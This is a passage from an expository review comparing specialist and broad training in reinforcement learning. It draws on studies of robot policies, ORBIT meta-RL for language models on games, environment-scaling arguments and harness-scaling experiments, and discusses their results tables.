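Removing structural bias slows learning in environments that do have structure. Lee and colleagues tested their transformer in a dark room with 100 squares and five actions. A learner that assumes nothing about the room's transition table must try all 500 combinations of square and action to learn how movement works. One that expects each action to have the same effect everywhere, apart from the walls, needs to try only five. An agent trained on arbitrary tables might eventually solve the room, but it would need a much longer search than an agent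 trained on rooms. *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning* accordingly prioritizes eventual performance over adaptation from a few examples.

Random tables also cannot represent every environment, because a table cannot list every value of a continuous quantity such as the angle of a robot's joint. *ICR-RL* (2025), which proposes a rival method, points out that OmniRL handles only discrete environments and depends on massive pretraining.

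### More objects or more rooms

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) gives the clearest separate measurements of performance on seen and unseen tasks. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues further trained Pi 0.5, the model from the banana experiment, in simulated homes. Each task was to pick up one kind of object in one scene. They trained on 1 to 144 tasks, with equal numbers of objects and scenes, so the 144 tasks covered 12 objects in each of 12 scenes.

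They compared three training methods. The simplest fine-tunes the policy on its own successful attempts. The second leaves the policy unchanged, trains a critic (a network that estimates the value of actions), and uses it to choose the best of 32 proposed actions. The third, OGPO, trains the policy to produce actions to which the critic assigns high values.

Policies trained on a single task did slightly better on the training tasks, on average, than policies trained on many. The gap was larger in LIBERO, a second set of robot tasks. On unseen tasks, the policies trained on many tasks did better. Training on one task made the policy worse than the original model on unseen objects, while broad training with a critic raised success by up to 39 percentage points on unseen objects and by up to 58 points in unseen scenes with familiar objects. Fine-tuning on successful attempts generalized much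 less.

Korniak and colleagues kept the original model's average success near 30% in every training set, so the larger sets were not simply easier or harder. The amount of data grew with the number of tasks, from 200 episodes for one task to 28,800 for 144. The slight loss on training tasks therefore occurred even though each task had as many episodes as a specialist's. If 200 episodes had been split among all 144 tasks, each would have had one or two, and the loss could have been far greater.

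The extra data might also explain part of the gain on unseen tasks, but a second experiment largely rules it out as the whole explanation. The experiment added either new scenes for one object or new objects, each in one scene, with the same number of episodes per task. Adding objects raised success above the original model's on unseen objects and unseen scenes. Adding scenes helped in other scenes but hardly improved on the original model with unseen objects, even with 16 scenes. A new object often requires a new grip, while a new scene mostly changes the camera image.

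Gains on an object depended on whether the training set included similar objects. With the second method, success rose from 24% to 44% with wine bottles and from 29% to 42% with atomizers, mostly when the training set grew to 144 tasks and included soap dispensers and salt shakers. OGPO reached only 12% with wine bottles, below the original model. Changing the policy's weights can evidently damage skills that the training tasks don't use. In LIBERO, where the tasks have less in common, Korniak and colleagues saw forgetting but no comparable generalization.

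A designer could save computation by accepting the small loss on training tasks. With equal data, 16 separate runs needed 2.9 times as many training steps as one run of the second method on 16 tasks to reach a similar improvement.

### New games for a language model

A language model can read the rules of an unfamiliar game, so it doesn't need a new input network for every domain, but it may still fail to learn from its own attempts. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to learn from their attempts, using a method called ORBIT. They trained the models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, then tested them on two games not used in training, Maze and Mastermind.

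The model plays each game instance three times in a row. The hidden facts, such as the layout of the maze or the secret code, stay the same, and the record of earlier attempts stays in the model's input. The reward is the number of successful attempts out of three. Suppose a model that does not learn from earlier attempts succeeds 30% of the time, for an average of 0.9 successes. A model that uses the first attempt to explore might succeed 10% of the time on that attempt and 60% on each later one, for an average of 1.3. Training on the total therefore favours exploration, which training on single attempts would discourage.

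Lin and colleagues also trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, on the same five games with a reward for single attempts. The table gives success on the third attempt.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22% | 27% |
| Five games, single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| Five games, three linked attempts (ORBIT) | 55% | 59% |

The two trained models were trained on the same games, so the difference between them comes from the training objective. Single-attempt training made the model worse at Mastermind. After failing its first attempt at a maze, the ORBIT model visited an average of 4.7 new squares on its second, compared with 4.1 for the single-attempt model and 1.6 for the untrained one. A larger ORBIT model with 14 billion parameters matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the two test games.

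ORBIT is good evidence that a model can carry a learning strategy over to new games, but it doesn't show how much variety this takes, because Lin and colleagues did not vary the number of games. They name that as a next step. Wordle and Mastermind also have a lot in common, since the player in both must work out a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. Removing Wordle from training would show how much of the gain in Mastermind depends on it.

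It is also unknown how much broad training reduces in-distribution performance. Lin and colleagues left the training games out of the evaluation because success on them usually saturates quickly, and they trained no specialist on Maze or Mastermind. An agent trained only on mazes might do much better than 55%.

### The case for scaling environments

Zhang and colleagues argue that agents need far more variety than this. They distinguish three ways to scale training: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and adding environments with different rules. Only the last, in their view, prepares an agent for changes in the rules themselves. Their formal argument uses $V(E)$, the agent's average return in environment $E$ after a fixed period of adaptation. If $E_0$ is the training environment and $p$ the wider distribution, the mismatch is

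$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{E\sim p}\left[\,\left|V(E)-V(E_0)\right|\,\right]$$

When $\Delta$ is above zero, they conclude, adding tasks inside $E_0$ does not generally optimize performance across environments.

That conclusion is true but weak, because even a perfect driver with nothing left to learn would have a mismatch above zero if the most they could earn was 10 points on a dry road and 6 on ice. Measuring regret instead would avoid this problem. The argument also covers only environments drawn from the training distribution $p$, so it doesn't establish that training on one collection of rules helps with rules outside it.

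Zhang and colleagues largely agree with the opposing views that specialization can be enough where the rules of a domain stay fixed, and that careful human design is often the fastest way to good environments. Their claim is about agents that must adapt when the rules change. For a fixed target, they suggest training on controlled variants of it, which is close to ordinary domain randomization.

Experiments with a fixed training budget test the effect of diversity more directly. *Forge* (2026) trained language models on either three or ten kinds of hard optimization problems. The ten-kind version used 3.3 times less data per kind, so the total amount of data was about the same. The average score on other benchmarks was 53.0 with three kinds and 53.6 with ten. The paper takes this as evidence that diversity matters more than quantity, but a gain of 0.6 points is weak evidence, especially since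 a change in the training schedule moved the same score by 0.2.

### Changing the software around the agent

Stronger evidence comes from varying an agent's harness, the software that connects a language model to its task. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bai, Song and colleagues divided the harness into five parts: instructions, tools, observation format, handling of past context, and working procedure. Three versions of each part give $3^5=243$ possible harnesses. Some versions gave the tools meaningless names or added tools that did nothing.

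Zhang and colleagues count a change of tools or observations as a new environment. Bai and colleagues treat harness scaling as separate from environment scaling, because the underlying task and world stay the same. Their comparison is also unusually well controlled, because the tasks and the number of training steps were the same whether the model trained with one harness or many.

They chose 18 harnesses for training so that every pair of versions from different parts appeared equally often. Each part has three versions, so any two parts have nine such pairs, and the number of harnesses must be a multiple of nine. A standard bound for five parts requires at least $1+5(3-1)=11$ harnesses, so 18 is the smallest possible number.

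The specialist in this study is a model trained only with the basic harness. The scores below are for a 30-billion-parameter model on ClawGym-Bench, a test of general office-style tasks.

| Training | Basic harness | 18 held-out harnesses | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic harness only | 59.82 | 48.12 | 46.02 |
| 18 harnesses | 59.63 | 58.60 | 49.62 |

Broad training lowered performance by 0.19 points with the expected harness, a difference small enough to be noise, and raised it by 10.48 points with the held-out harnesses. By the earlier break-even formula, broad training performs better on average if more than about 1.8% of use involves unfamiliar harnesses of this kind.

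However, the held-out harnesses combine familiar parts in new ways, as with low friction and low gravity in the first section. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was outside the designed set, and the gain there was only 3.6 points, which raises the break-even share to about 5%. Bai and colleagues did not train a specialist through Claude Code, but they did train models through OpenClaw, another complex harness from outside the set. Those models did worse on Claude Code than models trained on 18 simple harnesses.

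Some of the gain could come from difficulty rather than diversity, because a harness with meaningless tool names may be better practice than the basic one. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this by training specialists on each of three other harnesses, and broad training kept its advantage.

Training on more harnesses did not always help. The next table gives scores for a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model on ClawGym-Bench and PinchBench, a second set of realistic tasks. All the tests used the held-out harnesses.

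| Training harnesses | ClawGym-Bench | PinchBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.3 | 45.6 |
| 3, covering every version of every part | 48.8 | 49.0 |
| 18, chosen at random | 47.9 | 51.3 |
| 18, with balanced pairs | 52.8 | 56.2 |

On ClawGym-Bench, Bai and colleagues' agent did slightly better after training on three well-chosen harnesses than on 18 random ones. It did worse after training on all 243 harnesses than on a balanced set of 18, even though the full set included the harnesses used in the test. The training budget was fixed at 300 steps of 16 tasks each, so a harness in the set of 18 came up about 267 times, and one in the set of 243 only about 20 times. Seth and colleagues likewise found that their most diverse training lowered final success on new tasks in Banyan.
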